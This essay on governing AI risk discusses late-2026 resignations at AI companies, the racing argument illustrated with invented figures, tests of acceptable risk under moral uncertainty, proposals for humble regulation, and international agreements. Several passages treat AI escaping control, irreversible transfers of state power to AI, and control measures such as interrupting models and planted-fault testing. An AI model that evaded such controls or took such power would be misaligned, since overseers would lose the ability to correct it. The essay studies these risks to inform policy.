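In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years researching how to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he left two months before his company shares were due to vest. The timing is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right.

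Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him in public. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Hubinger also said that the worry was about future systems and that the risk from present models was low. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks.

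More warnings followed within days. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) describes two, both from safety researchers who had left Google DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai called on companies to slow down and coordinate. Josh Engels, who chose METR over offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, said that researchers still do not know how to make self-improving AI reliably safe.

On September 21, members of the United Nations' International Scientific Panel on AI responded at an event in New York. Joelle Barral, also a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The journalist Maria Ressa said that the debate had swung between killer robots and indifference. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate,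 and warned that if one side shouts, the other can too.

Bengio's distinction helps to sort the warnings. Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed much of it. Predicting whether AI will kill everyone by 2030 is a different matter, and working at a company does not make anyone a reliable judge of it. A careful warning separates reports of what colleagues believe from forecasts, and gives a probability and a date for each forecast. It can still be alarming, because someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction would mislead people by making it sound like a routine concern.

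The unilateralist's curse applies much more strongly to some disclosures than to others. In the 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published how the hydrogen bomb works, although the four governments thought to know the secret had each kept it. An employee of an AI company who published a model's weights or a method for making a weapon would similarly be deciding for everyone. Telling the public that the company skipped a safety test gives more people a say in the decision, so an employee needs less certainty to do it, especially if they have first tried the company's own channels and leave out details that would help an attacker.

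Warnings can also have effects their authors did not want. According to the Associated Press (AP), the companies used Coxon's post to draw attention to their own safety work shortly before they hoped to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the dangers but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Their chief executive, Amodei (2026), instead describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which a careful company publishes its safety methods, attracts talented people and so pushes its rivals to copy it. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks stopping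 would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely.

Some invented figures show what the argument needs. Suppose a company thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if its rival builds superintelligence first and 15% if it does so itself. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, it expects the risk to fall to 17.5%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and this adds more than 2.5 points, it should stay out. The argument therefore depends on four empirical claims:

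1. Rivals will build the system at about the same time whatever this company does.
2. The company's own work speeds up the race only a little.
3. The company is more careful than its rivals and will remain so under commercial pressure, or it makes them more careful.
4. Nothing else it could do with its people and money, such as campaigning for a joint slowdown, would lower the risk more.

The first claim has some support. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But a rival may be racing because this company is, so the rival's plans may depend on what this company does.

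The second claim is doubtful for a leading AI company. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate doesn't measure Anthropic's effect on other companies, but rivals can see its progress and respond.

Evidence on the third claim is mixed. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But it had already dropped its promise to pause alone, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received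 the full access the companies promised.

Coxon's objection concerns the fourth claim. He says in a post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), that trying to align superintelligence at speed should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better path. Amodei's call for joint limits suggests that he sees building and coordinating as compatible. Critics reply that a careful company in the race makes coordination harder. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti (2025) quotes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, argues that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

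Every competitor can sincerely believe the argument at once. People know their own company's precautions in detail but learn about rivals' precautions mainly when they fail. They also tend to join companies they trust, and people who found a company to build AI safely are likely to be those most optimistic about their ability to do it. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Each competitor is also right that others will go ahead, partly because the others believe the same about their rivals. But they cannot all be more careful than one another. If the risk is 20% whoever wins, and each new entrant adds 1 percentage point by speeding up the race, three companies that each meant to lower the risk would raise it to 23%.

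A company may report that its model adds little to the danger because rivals have similar models. If every company reported only this marginal risk, each could truthfully call its share small while the overall danger became unacceptable. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* therefore supports Anthropic's plan to report the absolute risk of its models as well as their marginal risk.

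Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That is right if they mainly want profit or power. Companies that mainly want to avoid disaster are in a different game. Suppose the risk would fall to 5% if both slowed down. Each company would then see these chances of disaster:

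| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| This company races | 17.5% | 15% |
| This company slows down | 20% | 5% |

Racing is better only if the rival races, so a company with these beliefs should want a binding agreement under which each company slows down if the others verifiably do the same. Whether it supports such an agreement is a useful test of the argument. thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, his case for building rests on AI's benefits and his confidence that it can be safe, and he should defend it on those grounds.

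On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed it, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. The main charges, set out in the center's *AISN #86*, are that the company is racing towards superintelligence, has weakened its safety commitments and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The center also says that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that this discourages criticism. If so, agreement within that field is weaker evidence in the company's favour than it looks.

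The signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, and people who want it to slow down. They could agree that the company's image is misleading without agreeing on what it should do instead. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the letter is an accusation about conduct, not a technical test of the models. The letter also does not show that the world would be safer without Anthropic. That depends on the four claims above. But the company should bear the burden of proof, because it is exposing other people to the risk and has a lot of money at stake in the answer. It could publish its estimates for each claim, say what evidence would make it stop, and let outsiders judge whether that evidence has appeared.

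### Working with people who hold other views

A person torn between views can divide their time in proportion to their credence in each, as a donor can divide money. It is often better to divide the work within a group. Suppose Ana and Ben both give equal weight to preventing extinction and to reducing the harm that AI does today. In an hour, Ana can do one unit of work on extinction risk or half a unit on present harms, and Ben's abilities are the reverse. If each splits a 40-hour week evenly, together they do 30 units of each kind of work. If each works only on what they do better, they do 40 units of each.

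The same deal can work when Ana cares mostly about present harms and Ben mostly about extinction, as long as each can check that the other keeps to it. Each would spend the week on the cause the other cares about more, and both causes would still gain. People who specialise in one problem may become too sure of its importance. Spending a few hours a month on the other side's best arguments would help guard against this.

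People who disagree about goals can often agree on a specific step, such as an if-then commitment. Someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary can still support "Pacing the Frontier", and opponents can all back incident reports and outside tests because each side expects the results to support its view. Working together on such steps is usually a better use of effort than running opposing campaigns that cancel each other out.

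Cooperation doesn't require people to adopt each other's beliefs, and it works better if they say what they privately think. In the example with five actors, a majority vote approves the harmful step only 3% of the time because each actor judges independently. If four of them copy the fifth, the figure returns to 16%.

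## How humility can be written into law and institutions

A regulator's decision binds everyone, including people who never agreed to it, whereas companies and researchers who disagree about AI can make deals with each other. Under Proceed or Staged, an uncontrolled system could harm someone who always thought the project reckless. Under Pause, a patient who would gladly have accepted the risk could die waiting for a drug. Neither can opt out, and many of the people affected live in other countries and have no vote. The regulator therefore owes them an explanation and needs a procedure that limits the damage if its judgement is wrong.

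### When it is acceptable to put others at risk

*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine tests of whether a risk is acceptable, out of the many proposed by philosophers and risk analysts. The traditional test is that the total expected benefits outweigh the total expected harms. A stricter version adds that no other way of reaching the same ends has a higher expected value. If *p*, the chance that AI proves hard to control, is 5%, Proceed passes the traditional test, with expected benefits of 95 and expected harms of 50. It fails the stricter one because Staged has a higher expected value. Both tests add up gains and losses across people, so a policy can pass even if some people bear most of the danger and get none of the benefit.

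Another test is informed consent. It works well in medicine, where a patient can accept or refuse a dangerous operation, but for a risk that everyone shares, it gives each person a veto. Hansson warned that this would lead to a "society of stalemates". None of the regulator's policies could pass, not even Pause, because the patients who would lose their treatment under it have not consented.

Hansson's own condition lies between these two. It requires the exposure to be part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other every day, for example, but nearly everyone gains from having roads, and the same traffic laws protect them all. The condition is stricter than a net-benefit test because each exposed person has to gain, not just the average person. A regulator could get closer to meeting it by making companies share the benefits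 of AI widely and compensate people they harm, including people abroad.

Two more of the tests are useful for AI. Under the first, a risk is acceptable to the extent that people could reverse, repair or compensate for the harm, which nobody could do for extinction or for a patient who died during a pause. The second is whether those who impose the risk hold arbitrary power over other people's safe options. A company that can release a dangerous model whenever it likes has such power even if it never uses it, so acting carefully would not be enough to pass this test.

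### Reasons that a government can give

An official may be unsure which of these tests is right, and maximising expected choiceworthiness is one way to handle that doubt. The main argument of van de Poel is that this method gives officials a calculation but no reasons to offer the public. His example is a government deciding on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. For simplicity, it knows what each option would do and is unsure only about how to judge the results:

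| Theory | Credence | No lockdown | Partial lockdown | Full lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (greatest overall benefit) | 0.3 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Social justice (protect the most vulnerable) | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Libertarian (minimise limits on freedom) | 0.2 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 26 | 26 | 31 |

The full lockdown wins. If a shopkeeper who has to close asks why, the official can truthfully reply that this option has the highest expected choiceworthiness and that the shopkeeper can check the arithmetic. But the shopkeeper still doesn't know what outweighed the loss of the business. If the libertarian scores were 50% larger, no lockdown would win by 32 to 31, and the official could give no moral reason for using the smaller scale.

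The official fails to meet a standard that van de Poel calls *weak justifiability*. Decision-makers meet it if they can state the moral reasons behind a decision and explain why, on balance, they think those reasons support it. They don't have to be right. An official who relied on the social justice theory alone could say that the lockdown protects the most vulnerable. The standard also allows weighing reasons against each other. The official fails to meet it because they multiply the strength of each reason by their confidence in a whole theory, and the total no longer shows how strong the reasons were.

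Defenders of the method can reply that people accept election results because the procedure is fair, without asking for the reasons behind each vote. But an election counts everyone's vote, while this calculation uses only one decision-maker's credences. Defenders can also argue that making the right decision matters more than explaining it. Van de Poel doubts that the method makes right decisions more likely, given the problem of comparing moral theories, and thinks officials can take moral doubt seriously and still give reasons for their decisions.

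A better reply is that officials need not use the calculation to explain their decision. In the earlier example with three moral theories, an official could defend Staged by saying that it keeps most of the benefits for people now alive while the tests reduce the danger to everyone else. Citizens can understand and dispute those reasons. The reasons would not explain why Staged, at 63, should beat Pause, at 60, but that lead was too small to rely on anyway. A regulator can therefore use expected choiceworthiness to find promising policies and expose inconsistencies, as long as it can defend its choice without citing the total. If the total is the only reason to prefer one policy to another, the regulator should say so and let elected representatives choose.

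Van de Poel prefers an alternative that brings in moral doubt at the start of the deliberation. He argues that moral theories often complement each other, so an official can take both total harm and individual freedom seriously without deciding which theory is true. Doubt can also create new reasons, for example to choose measures that officials can adjust later or to look for an option nobody has proposed. Officials would revise their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a method known as *reflective equilibrium*.

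One way to do this builds on Hansson's idea of *hypothetical retrospection*. Officials imagine each way a decision could turn out and ask whether the decision would still seem acceptable in hindsight. To allow for moral doubt, they repeat the exercise under each credible moral theory and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable under any of them. For the regulator, such outcomes include an uncontrolled system after Proceed and many preventable deaths after Pause. If every policy has such an outcome, the officials look for the least unacceptable one, and van de Poel allows that decision theory may help them at that stage.

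He admits that this is not yet a complete method. Two conscientious panels could follow it and recommend different policies. But the formal rules also give conflicting results. On his lockdown figures, the Borda count selects the partial lockdown, while maximin, applied across the theories, selects no lockdown. Deliberation at least leaves a record of reasons that others can challenge.

### What a vote can justify

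Having good reasons for a decision does not give someone the right to make it. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider the similar problem of who should choose the rules of conduct that developers build into AI systems. Nobody can justify a rule by showing that it is morally correct, because reasonable people disagree about moral principles and even about whether there are moral truths. Steingrüber and Baum call this a *justificatory gap*. Democratic procedures are meant to fill it by giving everyone affected a say, so that a rule can be legitimate without anyone having proved it right.

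Some people also defend democracy because they think groups judge better than individuals. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, but this falls to about 16% if each has only a 45% chance. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and that it could apply to a panel of experts as well. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is one of the things in doubt.

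They think a more promising argument is that people should have a say in rules that coerce them. Whether this applies to AI systems depends on whether the rules built into a system coerce its users. There is little doubt that a regulator's rules are coercive, since it can punish anyone who disobeys. But a national vote would give only some of the affected people a say, because it leaves out people abroad and people not yet born. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and favour combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against a monopoly over AI.

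### Proposals for humbler government

*Epistemic humility* means claiming no more confidence than the evidence and informed disagreement allow, and acting accordingly. Several writers have tried to make it a principle of government. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff criticised governments for relying on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which she called "technologies of hubris". She argued that these methods make people overconfident by focusing attention on what analysts already know, exclude anyone who cannot put an objection in technical terms, and work badly on problems outside their starting assumptions. For example, analysts had become very good at measuring the toxicity of single chemicals, while people were exposed to many at once.

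Jasanoff wanted officials, experts and citizens to ask four more questions about any project that would change society, starting early in its development: what is its purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can we know? The regulator's payoff table contains none of the answers. For example, it gives Staged 80 points if AI is controllable, whether the benefits go to a few shareholders or to millions of patients.

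Jasanoff did not think public participation would be enough. It may come too late to change a design, and publishing data can lead each side to attack the other's research instead of deliberating. In a later essay, she called for more attention to dissenting and minority views. She also wanted experts to admit when science cannot settle a question and the decision must rest on prudence and concern for the vulnerable. This is good advice, but an agency could claim to have followed it after holding a few public meetings.

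Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) that regulators should expect to be wrong and build learning into every stage of a rule's life. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, officials feared that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Regulators of AI may also be worrying about the wrong thing, so they need to be able to change the rules. Changing a rule is hard because agreeing on it takes so much effort that few people want to reopen it.

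The more an institution does based on a claim, the stronger the evidence for it should be. *Causal Humility* (2026) applies this principle to claims about whether an algorithm treats people fairly. An uncertain causal model may be good enough for exploratory research, but not for an official finding that a disparity is legitimate or that nobody needs to fix it. The principle applies beyond fairness, for example to AI safety tests. If a test misses half of all dangerous systems, passing it could justify a small, closely monitored next step, but not a certificate of safety.

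*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers build humility into AI systems by designing them to express uncertainty and point out trade-offs, so that people remain responsible for moral choices. This matters when governments use AI for advice, because officials may defer to a system that always sounds certain. Officials would still need humility themselves, because they could ignore the system's caveats.

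European digital laws show signs of humility but lack the means to act on it. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, an article in Network Law Review, assesses eight European Union digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria of adaptability. It describes them as "sensors without reflexes" because they contain review clauses and monitoring duties but lack ways to turn what officials learn into changes.

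A government can also change a rule because of political pressure, without having learned anything new about AI. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act before the law was fully in force, and The Regulatory Review notes that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence in the decision. The revision may have been wise even if political pressure prompted it.

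### A principle that outsiders can check

These proposals share a weakness, which is that almost any government could say it was being humble. The following version has four requirements that an outsider could check:

1. **Publish the disagreement.** Beside each major decision, the government publishes the range of credible estimates, the moral views it considered and the best arguments against its choice.
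2. **Protect against irreversible mistakes.** It takes no irreversible step that rests on one contested estimate or one moral view.
3. **Say what would change the rule.** It states in advance what evidence would make the rule stricter or looser, and what the change would be.
4. **Review on a set date.** It names who will review the rule and when, and what happens if they don't.

To apply the second requirement, officials need to test whether they would still take a step after replacing their estimate with another credible one and their moral view with another. Suppose the regulator wants to give companies a permanent right to publish their models' weights because the sceptics put *p* at 0.12%. It would refuse if it used the worried experts' 20%, so the step fails the test. A permanent ban based only on the 20% estimate fails for the same reason. A temporary halt can pass more easily, but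 not if it causes deaths that only one moral view would accept.

Suppose the regulator chooses Staged. It could publish the range from 0.12% to 20% and the thresholds, 2.6% and 16.7%, at which its choice would change. It could promise to halt training if its testers find fewer than half of the faults planted in a model, and to allow larger steps if they find more than 90% in two consecutive rounds. The rule could expire after two years unless the legislature renews it and publishes its reasons. These figures are invented, but commitments this specific would let critics check whether the regulator had kept them.

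Meeting all four requirements makes it easier for others to see a mistake and more likely that somebody can correct it. It does not guarantee a correct decision, since a government could publish every estimate, set a review date and still choose a bad policy.

### Precaution in weak and strong forms

The *precautionary principle* is an older and better-known attempt to guide decisions under scientific uncertainty. According to the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped, people often trace it to the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out one excuse for delay but does not require any particular measure.

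The 1998 Wingspread Statement sets out a strong version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. Applied to AI, this would require a company to show that its model is safe, rather than requiring a regulator to show that it is dangerous.

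The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" because it does not say how much precaution is enough. He also calls it incoherent because regulation can cause harm too. If the regulator applied the strong form consistently, it would have to reject Proceed and Staged because the system might escape control, and it would have to reject Pause because patients might die without new medicines. People may overlook this problem because they feel losses more strongly than missed gains and distrust new technology more than familiar dangers.

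Supporters could limit the strong form to catastrophes, which are worse than the loss of some benefits. This is reasonable, but the principle then no longer spares them from comparing the sizes and probabilities of the harms. Ethics Unwrapped adds that many versions of the principle apply only if the scientific evidence of danger passes some threshold, and experts disagree about whether the evidence on AI does.

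The weak form avoids Sunstein's charge of incoherence because it does not forbid anything. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) applies the principle similarly to AI systems that might be conscious, arguing that uncertainty can justify preventive institutions but does not oblige anyone to recognise AI systems as persons. The weak form lets the regulator adopt Staged before anyone has proved that AI is hard to control, but it does not help the regulator choose between Staged and Pause. The four requirements above do not fully settle that choice either, but they add conditions on how the regulator decides, which apply to permission as well as restriction.

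### Can humility be abused?

A government might use humility as an excuse to do nothing, saying that the evidence is unclear and that interfering would be arrogant. But The Regulatory Review points out that not acting is also a decision, because it shapes how the technology develops. A government that leaves companies alone should have to meet the same four requirements. It would have to publish the estimates that count against its choice and say what evidence would make it act. Officials who say "we need more research" fail the third requirement unless they also say which results they are waiting for and what they would do in response.

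People can also use the same uncertainty to argue for opposite policies. An October 2026 Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argues that experts have reached no consensus that AI could cause extinction, so governments should be prudent and avoid panic. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that even developers don't know how to control AI that is smarter than they are, so governments should prohibit such AI for the foreseeable future.

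Neither argument works without further premises. Experts can fail to agree that the danger is real without agreeing that it is small. Not knowing how to control a technology is a strong reason not to deploy it, but whether to prohibit its development also depends on what would be lost and whether governments could enforce the ban. Under the four requirements, the editorial would have to give the high estimates as well as the reassuring ones, and specify which incidents would change its conclusion. Supporters of a prohibition would have to replace "the foreseeable future" with a review date and conditions for lifting the ban.

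The principle still favours measures that people can reverse, so it sets a higher bar for a permanent ban than for a temporary halt, and a higher bar for publishing a model's weights than for letting people use the model through a company's servers. Someone who thinks a short pause would let less careful developers take an irreversible lead will say the halt is not really reversible. They may be right, in which case the second requirement applies to the halt too. The two sides would still disagree, but about the more specific question of how quickly the other developers could catch up.

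The hardest problem is that somebody has to decide which estimates and moral views are credible. If the regulator counts every view, one person with an extreme opinion could block any irreversible step, but a regulator free to exclude any view could make it look as if nobody disagrees. Jasanoff warns that when experts decide what counts as objective analysis, the public usually doesn't see the politics of that decision.

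A regulator can build some humility into its decisions by setting a lower standard for publishing a dissenting view than for letting it stop a decision. It can publish almost any dissent that comes with reasons and a statement of the dissenter's interests. A dissent should count against an irreversible step only if it also has the support of several qualified people who did not simply copy it from each other and who have responded to the main evidence against it. An independent body could apply these standards and publish the views it excludes.

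A moral view needs a somewhat different standard, because no track record or experiment can show that its supporters are competent. Officials could ask whether its supporters can explain it in terms that others understand, and whether they accept its consequences even when these go against their own interests. Applying these tests will still take judgement, and people will disagree about who should sit on the independent body. Courts and scientific journals have the same difficulty and manage it by letting different people review earlier decisions.

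### The international arrangements of 2026

The United Nations' International Scientific Panel on AI, created in 2025, is best placed to meet the first requirement. Its mandate is to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform the UN's deliberations, according to The Straits Times. Bengio, its co-chair, wants a global discussion that covers the uncertainty as well as the severity of the risks. To do so, the panel would have to publish the range of its members' estimates and the reasons of those who disagree, because a single agreed text could hide both. As an adviser, it cannot stop an irreversible step or change a rule, but it could propose what evidence should lead governments to do so.

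On November 9, 2026, a meeting of about fifty participants hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

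ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in detail. Signatories will publish test results in a public repository, using standard formats, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers will let qualified independent experts assess their models and set up ways to interrupt the models' operation.

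The repository would partly meet the first requirement, since outsiders could compare models. But it covers only results that are not sensitive, which often excludes the most alarming ones. A reasonable compromise would be a summary of how serious each withheld result was, without the details an attacker could use. Being able to interrupt a model helps with the second requirement, but only while the company still controls every copy. The third and fourth requirements are the least well met. ABC Color does not report which test result would oblige a company to interrupt a model, or when the signatories will review their promises.

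The declaration is also not binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says he has nothing against its contents, but that voluntary standards have failed before and regulators need to follow them up. Enforcement alone would not fix the declaration, because a regulator cannot enforce a promise to interrupt a dangerous model until someone defines what counts as dangerous.

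Three weeks later, on November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes to agree the compact at the group's summit on November 27 and 28 that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

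The institute did well on the first requirement when it said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, while warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute was not certain, but also said, "We're at the tipping point", as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports. The danger here, which *Causal Humility* describes, is that uncertainty can get lost as a finding passes from researchers into official policy. A published range of estimates would show whether the institute's evidence supports Burnham's stronger statement.

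Burnham also mentioned a kind of evidence that could be used for the third requirement. He said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though IBTimes UK notes that he gave no breakdown of the figures. A government could decide in advance that a rise of a certain size would lead to stricter rules. It would first have to define an AI-assisted attack and distinguish a real increase in attacks from better reporting.

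| Requirement | UN scientific panel | Paris Call | Proposed Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the disagreement | Can do so in its reports | Partly, through published test results | Partly, through openness about risks |
| Protect against irreversible mistakes | Can only advise | Partly, through ways to interrupt models | Human control, with details to be agreed |
| Say what would change the rule | Could propose the evidence | No trigger reported | No trigger announced |
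| Review on a set date | Can only advise | No date reported | Date for agreement, but none for review |

The compact is still a proposal, so governments could add what is missing before the summit. They would also need to pay for qualified reviewers. The Associated Press reports that the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. President Donald Trump has rejected international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That position meets none of the four requirements, because it makes everything depend on one person's judgement.

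### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, people disagreed about whether to ever hand important decisions to AI. Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A supporter of handing over some decisions could answer that if an AI system were better than people at deciding, for example, which patients to treat first, insisting on human control would lead to more deaths.

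The requirement about irreversible steps is useful because it distinguishes two kinds of decision that both sides may call "handing over". A hospital that uses an AI system to rank its patients can stop next week, and the step is reversible for the patients too if doctors can correct a bad ranking in time. The hospital can therefore go ahead on fairly ordinary evidence that the system works. A government that gave an AI system control of its army, courts and communications might be unable to take that control back, because it would have given away the means to do so.

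On present evidence, a transfer of that second kind fails the test on two counts. It rests on a contested estimate that the system will keep doing what people want, and if the estimate is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake. It also rests on a contested moral view that good results matter more than people governing themselves. Someone who values self-government in its own right would object even if the system never made an error.

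Burnham's word "always" also needs care. Later generations could lift a ban on permanent transfers, so the ban can pass the test that the transfer fails. But a government that followed the third requirement would still say what evidence might justify lifting the ban. If no evidence could, because the objection is about self-government and not safety, the government should say so openly, so that voters can see they are being asked to accept a moral view and not a forecast.

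The difficult cases are gradual ones, in which an agency takes an irreversible step without deciding to. It might let AI draft its decisions, then let it make the routine ones, and then stop training people to make them at all. Officials could have reversed each step at the time, but after ten years there might be nobody left at the agency who knows how to do the work. The agency can check whether this has happened by switching the system off for a week each year and having its staff make the decisions.
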